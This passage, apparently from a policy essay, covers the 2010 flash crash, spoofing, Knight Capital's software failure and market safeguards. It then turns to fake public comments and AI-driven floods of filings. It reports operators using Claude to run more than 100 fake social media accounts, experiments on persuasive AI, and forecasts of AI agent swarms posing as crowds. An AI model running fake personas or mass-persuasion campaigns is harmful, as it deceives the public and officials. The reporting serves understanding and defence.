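The Dow reached its low of 9,872.57 between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m., about 9.2% below the previous day's close. That was just short of the first threshold, but reaching it would not have stopped trading so late in the day, when a halt required a 20% fall.

Much of the damage also did not show up in an index of 30 companies. Procter & Gamble fell 36% below its 2:40 price, while most of the others fell by less than 10%. Across the market, about 200 securities had lost almost all their value at their lowest point.

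No official stopped the crash. The E-mini and the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and even a well-staffed agency would have needed longer to find out whether there was a good reason for the fall. The human part of the system therefore failed the response-time test, because extra staff could not have acted soon enough. The five-second pause worked because it was automatic. Traders could still submit orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. One recovery doesn't prove that the pause stopped the crash, but the timing is persuasive, especially because the mutual fund that was selling E-minis kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose.

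Defenders of existing rules can point out that this pause already existed and had worked several times during the 2008 financial crisis. But it applied only to one exchange's products, and no equivalent pause stopped trading in a share everywhere.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, a cutoff they chose after the crash. Under this rule, the sale of a $40 share was cancelled at $15.90 but stood at $16.10. The trade counts in the preliminary report include about 87,000 trades at 10% to 60% below the 2:40 price. The sellers in those trades received between $107 million and $210 million less than they would have at 2:40.

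The exchanges decided which trades to cancel on the day of the crash, so their power to correct trades still worked, though under strain. But before that decision, uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled gave firms a reason to stop buying, which helped cause more bad trades.

### The dispute over the cause

Many people in the industry doubted that one sale could do so much, including most of those at a trading conference that autumn, according to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*. The fund's 75,000 contracts made up only about 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day, but that comparison is misleading because traders were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, so other traders had to be willing to hold the difference.

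In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders caused the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account behind each one. Among accounts that traded back and forth without building up large holdings, they classed the most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The relationship between price changes and holdings was the same on 6 May as on the earlier days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for market makers. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed most of the fund's sale. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

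The finding that high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour clears them of starting the crash, but it doesn't rule out that they made it worse, because the same behaviour can do more harm when conditions change. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the official account, which drew on an early version of it, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it.

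In April 2015 police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who had been spoofing the E-mini market. Spoofing means placing orders the trader intends to cancel, so that others think there are more buyers or sellers than there are. On 6 May 2010, Sarao's fake sell orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell, according to the court order announced by the CFTC (2016). His program modified them more than 81,000 times that day, yet he sold only 81 contracts through it, as Hedgeweek reported. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days.

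American authorities accused Sarao of contributing to the crash, not of causing it alone, and the evidence supports that charge. His program cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Removing fake offers to sell should, if anything, have relieved the pressure. The fake offers may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, leaving fewer when the fund needed them. But Sarao had manipulated the market on at least eleven other days without a comparable crash, and the fund had made a sale of similar size before. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The most plausible explanation is that a hurried sale reached a market with few buyers, and that computers then reacted to one another.

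The official investigation had missed Sarao. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* took the 2010 report to mean there had been no manipulation. Even in 2015, investigators were "fairly naive" about cheating in electronic markets, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Sarao showed them recordings of his trading and taught them what to look for. The government reprogrammed its detection software with his help, and prosecutors later charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing. Sarao had faced up to 380 years in prison. The judge instead gave him a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had spent in jail, according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

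Market manipulation was already illegal in May 2010, and Congress explicitly banned spoofing two months later. Neither prohibition could have stopped the flash crash, and the fund's sale was lawful.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, almost collapsed in 2012 without any manipulation or panic. In late July its staff incorrectly installed new software in the system that sent customers' orders to exchanges. On 1 August the mistake activated an old function that the firm no longer used but had never removed. Because of a code change in 2005, that function no longer stopped when an order had been filled, so the system kept sending more orders.

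The SEC (2013) found that in the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares, took on several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a competitor.

Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alarms, so staff may have had little reason to treat them as urgent. People who supervise AI agents face the same problem.

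The SEC had already introduced a rule in 2010 that required firms with direct access to exchanges to control the risks before sending orders. A simple control would have compared the number of orders leaving Knight's system with the number entering it, and stopped the system when far more were leaving. Knight had no adequate control at the point where orders left its system, and its limits on financial exposure didn't cover the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating.

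The SEC's first case under the rule ended in a $12 million penalty, fourteen months after the accident. The penalty was tiny compared with the loss, which had already given every trading firm a strong reason to check its software. It is hard to see how a larger fine would have helped, because Knight had not meant to take the risk. The rule rightly required controls in advance, but it left firms to build them, and the SEC did not act on Knight's failure to do so until after the loss.

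### Price bands and new halts

Regulators fixed the trading halts unusually quickly. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses across all exchanges for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes. In September it extended them to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds. The exchanges also stopped market makers from using stub quotes.

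This kind of pause began only after the price had moved, so an investor could still get a terrible price just before it. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that in May 2012 the SEC approved price bands to prevent such trades. The exchanges' computers calculate each share's average price over the last five minutes and refuse trades too far above or below it. For most large companies the limit is 5% during the main part of the day, so if a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it for less than $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

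At the same time, the SEC approved new market-wide halts based on falls in the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its lowest, so the new rule would have halted the market.

The price bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most of the halts involved exchange-traded funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper. This arbitrage becomes risky when some of those shares are not trading and their value is unclear. The SEC's chair said that some funds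 had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets, as reported in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*. Differences in how exchanges responded worsened the disruption, and the exchanges later agreed to harmonise their procedures, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

A safeguard that acts on one security at a time can disrupt trading in related securities. This was also a concern in 2010, when some blamed the New York Stock Exchange's trading pauses for driving orders to venues with fewer buyers. Others thought the pauses had attracted buyers and limited the fall in prices.

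The market-wide halts performed better in March 2020. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and all the exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes each time. Trading then resumed without a breakdown like that of 2010. The index still closed 12% lower on 16 March, but that isn't evidence that the halts failed, because the regulators who created them in 1988 said they were not trying to stop prices from reaching new levels. A more serious objection is that traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. The rapid fall between the two halts of 1997 is consistent with this, though bad news could have produced the same pattern.

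The SEC made all these changes under powers it already had, which is good evidence for the modest version of the argument that existing law is enough. The strong version fails here because the old market-wide halts, cancellations and penalties could not do what an automatic limit on each trade could.

### A race measured in milliseconds

Fast trading also has a cost on ordinary days that price bands don't address. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in an index fund for $100.01. The futures price then jumps, so the shares are now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to withdraw the offer, while ten fast traders send orders to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time. If all eleven firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one in eleven chance of being first, and will otherwise lose four cents a share. Economists call this sniping. Market makers recover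 the losses by charging everyone else a wider spread.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race for speed results from a flaw in how exchanges work, and that competition won't fix it. They compared the price of the E-mini futures contract with that of a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each opportunity did not fall. Firms spent heavily on faster equipment just to keep up with one another.

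They proposed collecting orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw the offer. If the message arrived too late, the ten traders would have to bid against one another, which would push the price towards $100.05. Being a millisecond faster would seldom matter. Kirilenko and colleagues found trading patterns consistent with sniping. When high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices tended to rise in the next and stay higher for at least 20 seconds.

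The main argument for leaving the system alone is that automation has made trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied a 2003 change that made it easier for computers to trade on the New York exchange. The exchange introduced the change for some shares before others, which allowed a fair comparison. Automated trading increased and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. Both papers could be right, since computers may be cheaper than human market makers and cheaper still without the sniping. Narrow spreads in normal trading are also poor evidence of how a market will behave in a crisis. On 6 May the E-mini had ample depth in the morning but almost none at 2:45 p.m.

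Batch auctions probably wouldn't have prevented the flash crash. There would have been 140 auctions in the 14 seconds when fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts, and the fund's program would have kept selling in each one. Batch auctions are meant to address a different problem, the kind Chesterman describes, in which everyone obeys the rules but greater speed still makes the result worse.

### Reconstructing what happened

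After a crash, regulators have to find out who did what. For decades the SEC obtained trading records by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. In the late 1980s it replaced these with electronic requests, which are still called blue sheets. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they are of little use against spoofers, who cancel nearly all their orders. Exchanges later built more detailed records, but each covered only part of the market.

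The 2010 investigation was laborious because exchanges recorded orders in different ways and one trader could appear under several names at different brokers. SEC staff collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares, and CFTC staff had received more than 307,000 files by the time of the preliminary report. The two agencies took 147 days to publish their final report on the 20 minutes of trading.

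In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that follows every order for shares or listed options from the moment a broker receives it, through any changes, until someone fills or cancels it. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the database complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. By comparison, regulators began fixing the trading halts five weeks after the crash and took about two years to design them properly.

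The plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, at an annual cost of $55.8 million. In 2024 the system handled 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, less than five times the planned cost. But this is still a case of strain, because the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 in the plan to about $1.60. The SEC and the exchanges then looked for savings, partly by dropping some requirements, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

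The older tools were good enough for investigators to reconstruct the crash in 2010, but they came closer to failing at detecting spoofing. The CFTC received every completed futures trade overnight but had to make a special request for the rest of the order book, so hiring more people to study the daily trades would not have revealed Sarao's cancelled orders. The audit trail solves this problem for shares and options but not for futures, the market where Sarao spoofed and where the flash crash began.

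People also disagree about whether regulators should hold such a record. It tracks everyone's orders, including those of investors not suspected of anything, much like the location database that the Supreme Court considered in *Chatrie*. A thief who broke into it could learn a great deal about people's finances. Opponents have challenged the SEC's authority to require the system at all, and in February 2026 a Texas court agreed to keep that case on hold until mid-July. A federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangements for the system in 2025, and opponents returned to that court in March 2026.

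The SEC has already removed much of the personal information. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers for individuals. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details they had already stored. In its April release, the SEC asked whether to go further and invited comments on privacy, security and cost.

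Regulators can still use a code to follow a customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. This restores some of the privacy that customers lost to the database, but it slows investigations. A few more days would hardly matter in a case like Sarao's, which took five years to reach an arrest, though the delay would matter a great deal if anyone used the audit trail to stop a crash in progress.

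## Automated propaganda and fake public comments

Sarao's fake orders worked because other traders took them as a sign of how many people wanted to sell. People can fake opinions in much the same way. Social media users notice how many others seem to share a view, legislators count their letters, and government agencies publish the number of comments they receive on a proposed rule. They all tend to assume that each post, letter or comment comes from a different person, which was roughly true when each letter required a stamp and half an hour of someone's time.

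### How a few people become a crowd

The cheapest method is a bot, a program that posts messages or fills in forms automatically. If a bot sends the same text every time, software can group the copies in seconds, so bot operators vary the words. A sentence with eight parts and three interchangeable phrases for each part has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. But an investigator who works out the template can find all the versions.

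In paid account networks, each employee plays several invented characters, who write naturally and answer replies. Wages limit the size of such a network. If one employee can keep ten characters convincing, 1,000 characters need 100 employees. A language model removes most of that cost because it can write a different message for each character without a template and hold a conversation.

### The Internet Research Agency

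The best-known network of fake accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company linked to the government. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, its staff posed as Americans on social media. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* (Herz, 2020) describes how they set up Facebook groups on divisive issues, bought thousands of advertisements, promoted anti-immigrant rallies and spread false stories of voter fraud.

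American law already covered much of this. Foreigners may not spend money to influence American elections, and people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register with the Justice Department. But the registration requirement is little use when the people who should register are pretending to be someone else. The rules on labelling political advertisements applied mainly to paid ones, and most of the agency's posts were unpaid.

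In February 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, indicted the agency, two related companies and 13 Russians. None of the 13 has stood trial, and the Justice Department dropped the charges against the two companies in 2020, shortly before their trial. More prosecutors would not have helped, since the defendants were in Russia. By the usual test, this part of the regime had broken down, but the defendants' location was a bigger reason than the number of accounts, since someone in Russia with one fake account would have been just as hard to arrest.

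Social media companies had their own rules against fake accounts and could enforce them without arresting anyone, much as mail providers filter spam. But they identified most of the agency's accounts only after the election. Twitter later found more of these accounts but did not update its published estimate of how many views the accounts' posts had received.

### Wide reach and little measured effect

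Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored posts over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) puts the figure for American Twitter users at 32 million in the eight months before the election. Both figures count people who had at least one such post in their feeds, whether or not they read it.

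To look for effects, Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts in their feeds. In the last month, the average respondent received about four posts a day from the agency's accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading, because 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure over the whole campaign. If the last month followed the same pattern, about 15 people each received 280 of these posts a day, while everyone else averaged little more than one. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans, most of whom presumably would have voted for Donald Trump anyway, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

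Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size social scientists usually call small. Their best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

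Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them, the top of that interval, would have been about 0.16 points across the whole electorate. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, but a gain of 0.16 points would have been too small to change the result in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin unless the effect was much stronger there.

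So the agency reached many people but had little measured influence. The study can't prove that the posts had no effect, because people weren't randomly assigned to see them. It also leaves out Facebook and the separate Russian operation that hacked Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction. After years of news about the posts, even Americans who never saw one may have lost some trust in elections.

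A conversation can be much more persuasive than a post. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with AI models, covering 19 models and 707 issues. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinions by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale, and a model optimised for persuasion moved them by about 16. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and giving it better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

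These effects are far larger than any Eady and colleagues found, but the participants had agreed to spend several minutes talking to a machine about politics. A propagandist has to find people willing to do that, and most people scrolling through a feed aren't willing. The propagandist's opponents can also use the same models.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry about swarms of cooperating AI agents that imitate how people behave in groups. A swarm could combine the two methods by arguing with thousands of people individually while appearing to be a crowd that already agrees. This is a forecast, and they accept that the eventual impact is uncertain.

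In April 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more modest operation. A firm that sold influence to political clients had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The lack of viral posts is weak evidence about the most skilled operations, because investigators are more likely to catch clumsy ones.

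### The net neutrality comments

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster access to them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. After an investigation, the New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

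| Who submitted them | Fake comments | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For |
| A 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Against |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against |

The Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* explains that the student used software to invent names. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry's campaign, which used real names. That came to about 49 cents a comment, the price of a first-class stamp in 2017, so the industry got little benefit from automation. The student, however, could never have afforded to mail 7.7 million letters.

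The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers. According to the Attorney General's description, quoted in Law&Crime, their main method was to offer rewards on a website, such as discounted children's films or a free trial of a male enhancement product, in exchange for personal information. Beside the offer was a request to join the campaign against net neutrality. This was supposed to produce about 80% of the comments, and online advertisements the rest. Instead, the lead generators copied names and addresses they already had and said that those people had agreed. One company used details that thieves had stolen and posted online. One comment urging repeal carried the name of a New York man who had been dead for seven years.

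The industry wanted a large number of comments. In internal documents, it discussed giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover", and one executive, himself a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported him.

The Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's role. But she found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and three more settled in 2023 for $615,000 in total (Insurance Journal, 2023). The penalties came to more than the campaign cost, which should make other lead generators more careful. But the people who wanted the comments paid none of these penalties, and the first settlement came more than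 three years after the FCC voted.

The FCC had refused to wait, and repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two. It reasoned that a comment's content mattered, regardless of the name on it. In a letter defending the decision, the FCC said it "did not rely on or cite" comments that stated support or opposition without giving reasons. When people complained that someone had commented in their name, it invited them to file a statement saying so, which would join the original comment in a record of more than 22 million.

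Even counting the fake comments was difficult. Earlier text analysis had suggested that about 17 million comments supported repeal and 5 million opposed it, and that automated campaigns for repeal had produced most of the total. The Attorney General later found more than 9 million fake comments against repeal, nearly twice the total number of comments the earlier analysis had found on that side. The text analysts could recognise templates but had no way to subpoena a marketing firm or find the student.

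### A test in Idaho

In 2017, investigators could recognise much of the automated text. Two years later, Max Weiss tested whether automated comments were still recognisable when a language model wrote them. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how he adapted the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using past public comments. For the test, he chose a federal website taking comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

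Over four days in October 2019, Weiss's program submitted 1,001 comments. They made up 55% of the 1,810 the site received, and he stopped once they were a majority. Many discussed relevant matters such as cost, paperwork and how many people would lose coverage. He then withdrew the comments so they wouldn't affect the decision.

He also asked 108 people, recruited online, to separate his program's comments from the others after some practice on easier examples. They classified the program's comments correctly 49.6% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. These readers were not Medicaid officials, who might have noticed mistakes about policy, and they judged comments one at a time, so they could not look for patterns across the whole set. But GPT-2 was a free model, and a very weak one by 2026 standards.

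Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people find easy and computers find hard. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, also advised agencies to check that commenters were human. Picture-recognition puzzles were a reasonable defence in 2019, but current models can recognise pictures well.

### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

In June 2025 the board of the agency that regulates air pollution in much of Southern California considered fees starting at $50 on new gas water heaters and $100 on new gas furnaces. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives only a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected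 the proposal by seven votes to five.

Staff were suspicious and contacted about 175 of the apparent senders, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three said they had written nothing. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion. Even if those five people were typical, a sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails being forged.

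AI's role is equally uncertain. A state legislative committee and several local government associations have described the emails as AI-generated. But the *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found it unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's software can help people write individual letters, and its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region to get the emails. Some or most of the emails may have come from residents who disliked the fees.

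Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board also had other reasons to hesitate. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, said almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The vote was seven to five, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie, and the emails could have mattered without being the main reason. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

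### Comments are not votes

People who say that fake voices have broken public participation may mean that officials can no longer count comments to learn what the public thinks, or that the public can no longer have an informed debate. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Herz thinks it hardly matters if fake comments make the count unreliable, and he compares them to pink eye, which looks terrible but isn't a serious problem. An American agency has to consider the relevant points in the comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court will set aside a rule if the agency's only defence is that many people liked it. A thousand identical comments therefore carry no more legal weight than one. Herz argues that faking a vote is easy but "it is impossible to fake a useful comment", because a comment's value lies in what it contains.

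He is also right that the count was never a good measure of opinion, because the people who comment aren't a representative sample. Washington State had a similar dispute in February 2026 over a proposed income tax on high earners. Residents can sign in online for or against a bill, and an initial review found more than 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reports. Supporters of the tax said fraud had inflated the opposition. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) objected that this claim came from a group that favoured the tax and had examined only the sign-ins against it. There was no sign that anyone had used AI. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular* points out that sign-ins mostly measure how well interest groups organise their supporters, but that some lawmakers still consider them.

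That last habit is the main weakness in Herz's reply. The law may direct officials to ignore the count, but the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on the assumption that they wouldn't. Herz concedes that political appointees may care more about numbers than career staff do, and that nobody has properly studied how much influence mass comments have. He doubts they change many decisions, because an agency is more likely to cite false support for something it already wanted to do. Local board members are under less pressure than agencies to justify a decision with evidence, especially a decision to do nothing.

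When an advocacy group submitted 20,000 signed letters, officials could at least infer that it had persuaded 20,000 people to sign them. They can no longer infer this from the number of comments when a student can produce 7.7 million alone. Hiring more clerks would not make the count meaningful again, but officials who want to know what the public thinks can use opinion polls, in which pollsters choose whom to ask.

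The effect on informed debate is harder to judge. Agencies could lose useful comments among useless ones, which Herz, borrowing from other researchers, calls the haystack problem. Software easily groups copies, but a language model can word every comment differently. If an agency received a million such comments and staff spent two minutes on each, reading them would take about 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 18 people. An agency could manage that for one major rule, and software that sorts comments by argument would reduce the work, so this counts as strain. Genuine submissions that people write with AI may be a greater burden for offices that must answer each person individually.

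False testimony is a more serious threat to the quality of debate. A legal argument is equally good whoever makes it, but an account of losing health insurance is evidence only if someone actually lost it. Some of Weiss's machine-written comments described personal experience. Herz treats invented biographies as an old problem that agencies can handle by checking facts. That is reasonable for the few claims that could change a decision, but less reassuring when an agency receives 500 differently worded accounts of the same hardship and has no practical way to tell how many are true.

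Herz's reply doesn't apply to social media, because no official there has a duty to weigh the reasons people give. But the best measurements so far, from 2016, give little support to the claim that fake accounts have ruined public debate. The persuasion experiments are still a good reason to keep measuring.

### Proving that a commenter is a person

Most of the fixes the Administrative Conference suggested in 2021 were modest. Agencies could group identical comments, label those they knew a computer had written, and let people request the removal of comments filed in their names. These steps would help victims and make the record easier to read, though people can request removal only if they discover the comment.

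California went further in September 2026 with *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026). Under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking, an AI system no longer counts as a "person" who may take part. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. California's earlier bot law didn't clearly cover this, because it applied only to deception meant to sell something or influence a vote in an election.

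People may still use AI to take part themselves, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Legislators thus made the amount part of the rule, contrary to the premise that a change in amount makes no legal difference. The limit would apply to one person who sent 20,000 letters, but not to 20,000 people who each sent one letter written by a campaign's software.

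The law may be difficult to enforce. It lets agencies use the detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide, but *SB 1159* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes those tools as covering images, audio and video. They might expose a fake speaker at an online hearing, but they wouldn't detect an AI-written comment. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud.

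A proof-of-personhood credential would avoid the need to detect AI. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's eyes. Cryptography then lets the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website receives a code that is the same each time that person uses the site, so it can refuse a second account. The code is different on every other site, which makes the person's accounts hard to link.

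In principle, this would allow one comment per person without requiring names. But people would have to trust the issuer, which has to check their biometrics or documents and might keep a list of applicants. A worker who wants to tell a regulator about an employer's safety violations has good reason to fear a system that could link the comment to them, even if its designers say it can't. People who lack documents or don't want their eyes scanned might lose the chance to comment at all. Anonymous argument also has a long history in American politics. Three men argued for the Constitution under the single name "Publius", and readers could judge their arguments without knowing who wrote them.

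Credentials would have done little to reduce the Internet Research Agency's reach on Twitter. In the study by Eady and colleagues, 1% of the agency's accounts produced 89% of the posts that reached respondents, so it could have kept most of its audience even after losing most of its accounts. By election day, at least three-quarters of the exposure came from ordinary users who had shared the posts.

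A credential also doesn't show that its holder wrote the comment or believes it. When the SEC was considering a rule on advice to shareholders, its chairman cited letters from ordinary investors that an industry-funded group had organised. One of the supposed authors later said that a public affairs firm had written her letter, and that she had read it and let the firm use her name. She would have passed any test of personhood. The lead generators expected people to join the net neutrality campaign while signing up for a free trial, and some of those people might lend a credential just as readily.

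## AI-written claims, appeals and lawsuits

Most people who use AI to deal with a government don't need a fake identity. A claimant who asks a chatbot to write an appeal against a benefits decision is a real person with a right to appeal, and would pass any check that she is human. But these appeals burden the benefits office, which now receives more and longer ones and may have to answer them all.

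*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term agentic flooding for cases in which AI agents bring a government service so many more requests, or such complicated ones, that it comes under substantial strain. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web. Flooding can be quantitative, meaning more requests, or qualitative, meaning each request takes more work, for example because a two-page complaint has become a 20-page one. Limiting how many requests one person may send can reduce quantitative flooding but probably not qualitative flooding.

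### Eighty-four suspected floods

Schmitz and colleagues looked at 13 areas of government, such as tax, benefits and justice, in 12 countries. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected, then narrowed the list through further searches and human checks. They counted a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

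Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, then submitted it by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own.

The dataset can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that it does. It could include offices that wrongly blamed AI for a surge, and it omits any that never noticed AI's role. Only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. AI-written text may also dominate the cases because staff can recognise a rambling letter full of odd citations, whereas a form that AI filled in looks like any other. The researchers argue that officials in many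 countries and services would all have to be wrongly blaming AI. That is reasonable, but less persuasive if the officials have been reading the same news stories.

### Americans suing without a lawyer

The figures for American federal courts are much better. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record steps such as motions, responses and judges' orders. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026.

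| | Before AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Share of all cases | About 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Docket entries in such a case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Complaints flagged for AI text | 0.1% | 18% (early 2026) |

The average court's docket entries for new self-represented cases rose by 158%, as the number of cases nearly doubled and each had 38% more entries. Filings grew mostly in areas where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patents or securities fraud. The growth has continued, with 29,323 new self-represented suits by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

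Outcomes are harder to measure for recent cases, because the ones that have already ended are necessarily short. Shah and Levy therefore compared only cases they could follow for at least 180 days. The share resolved within that time was about the same as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63% of the resolved cases, up from 60%, and 23% settled, up from 20%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

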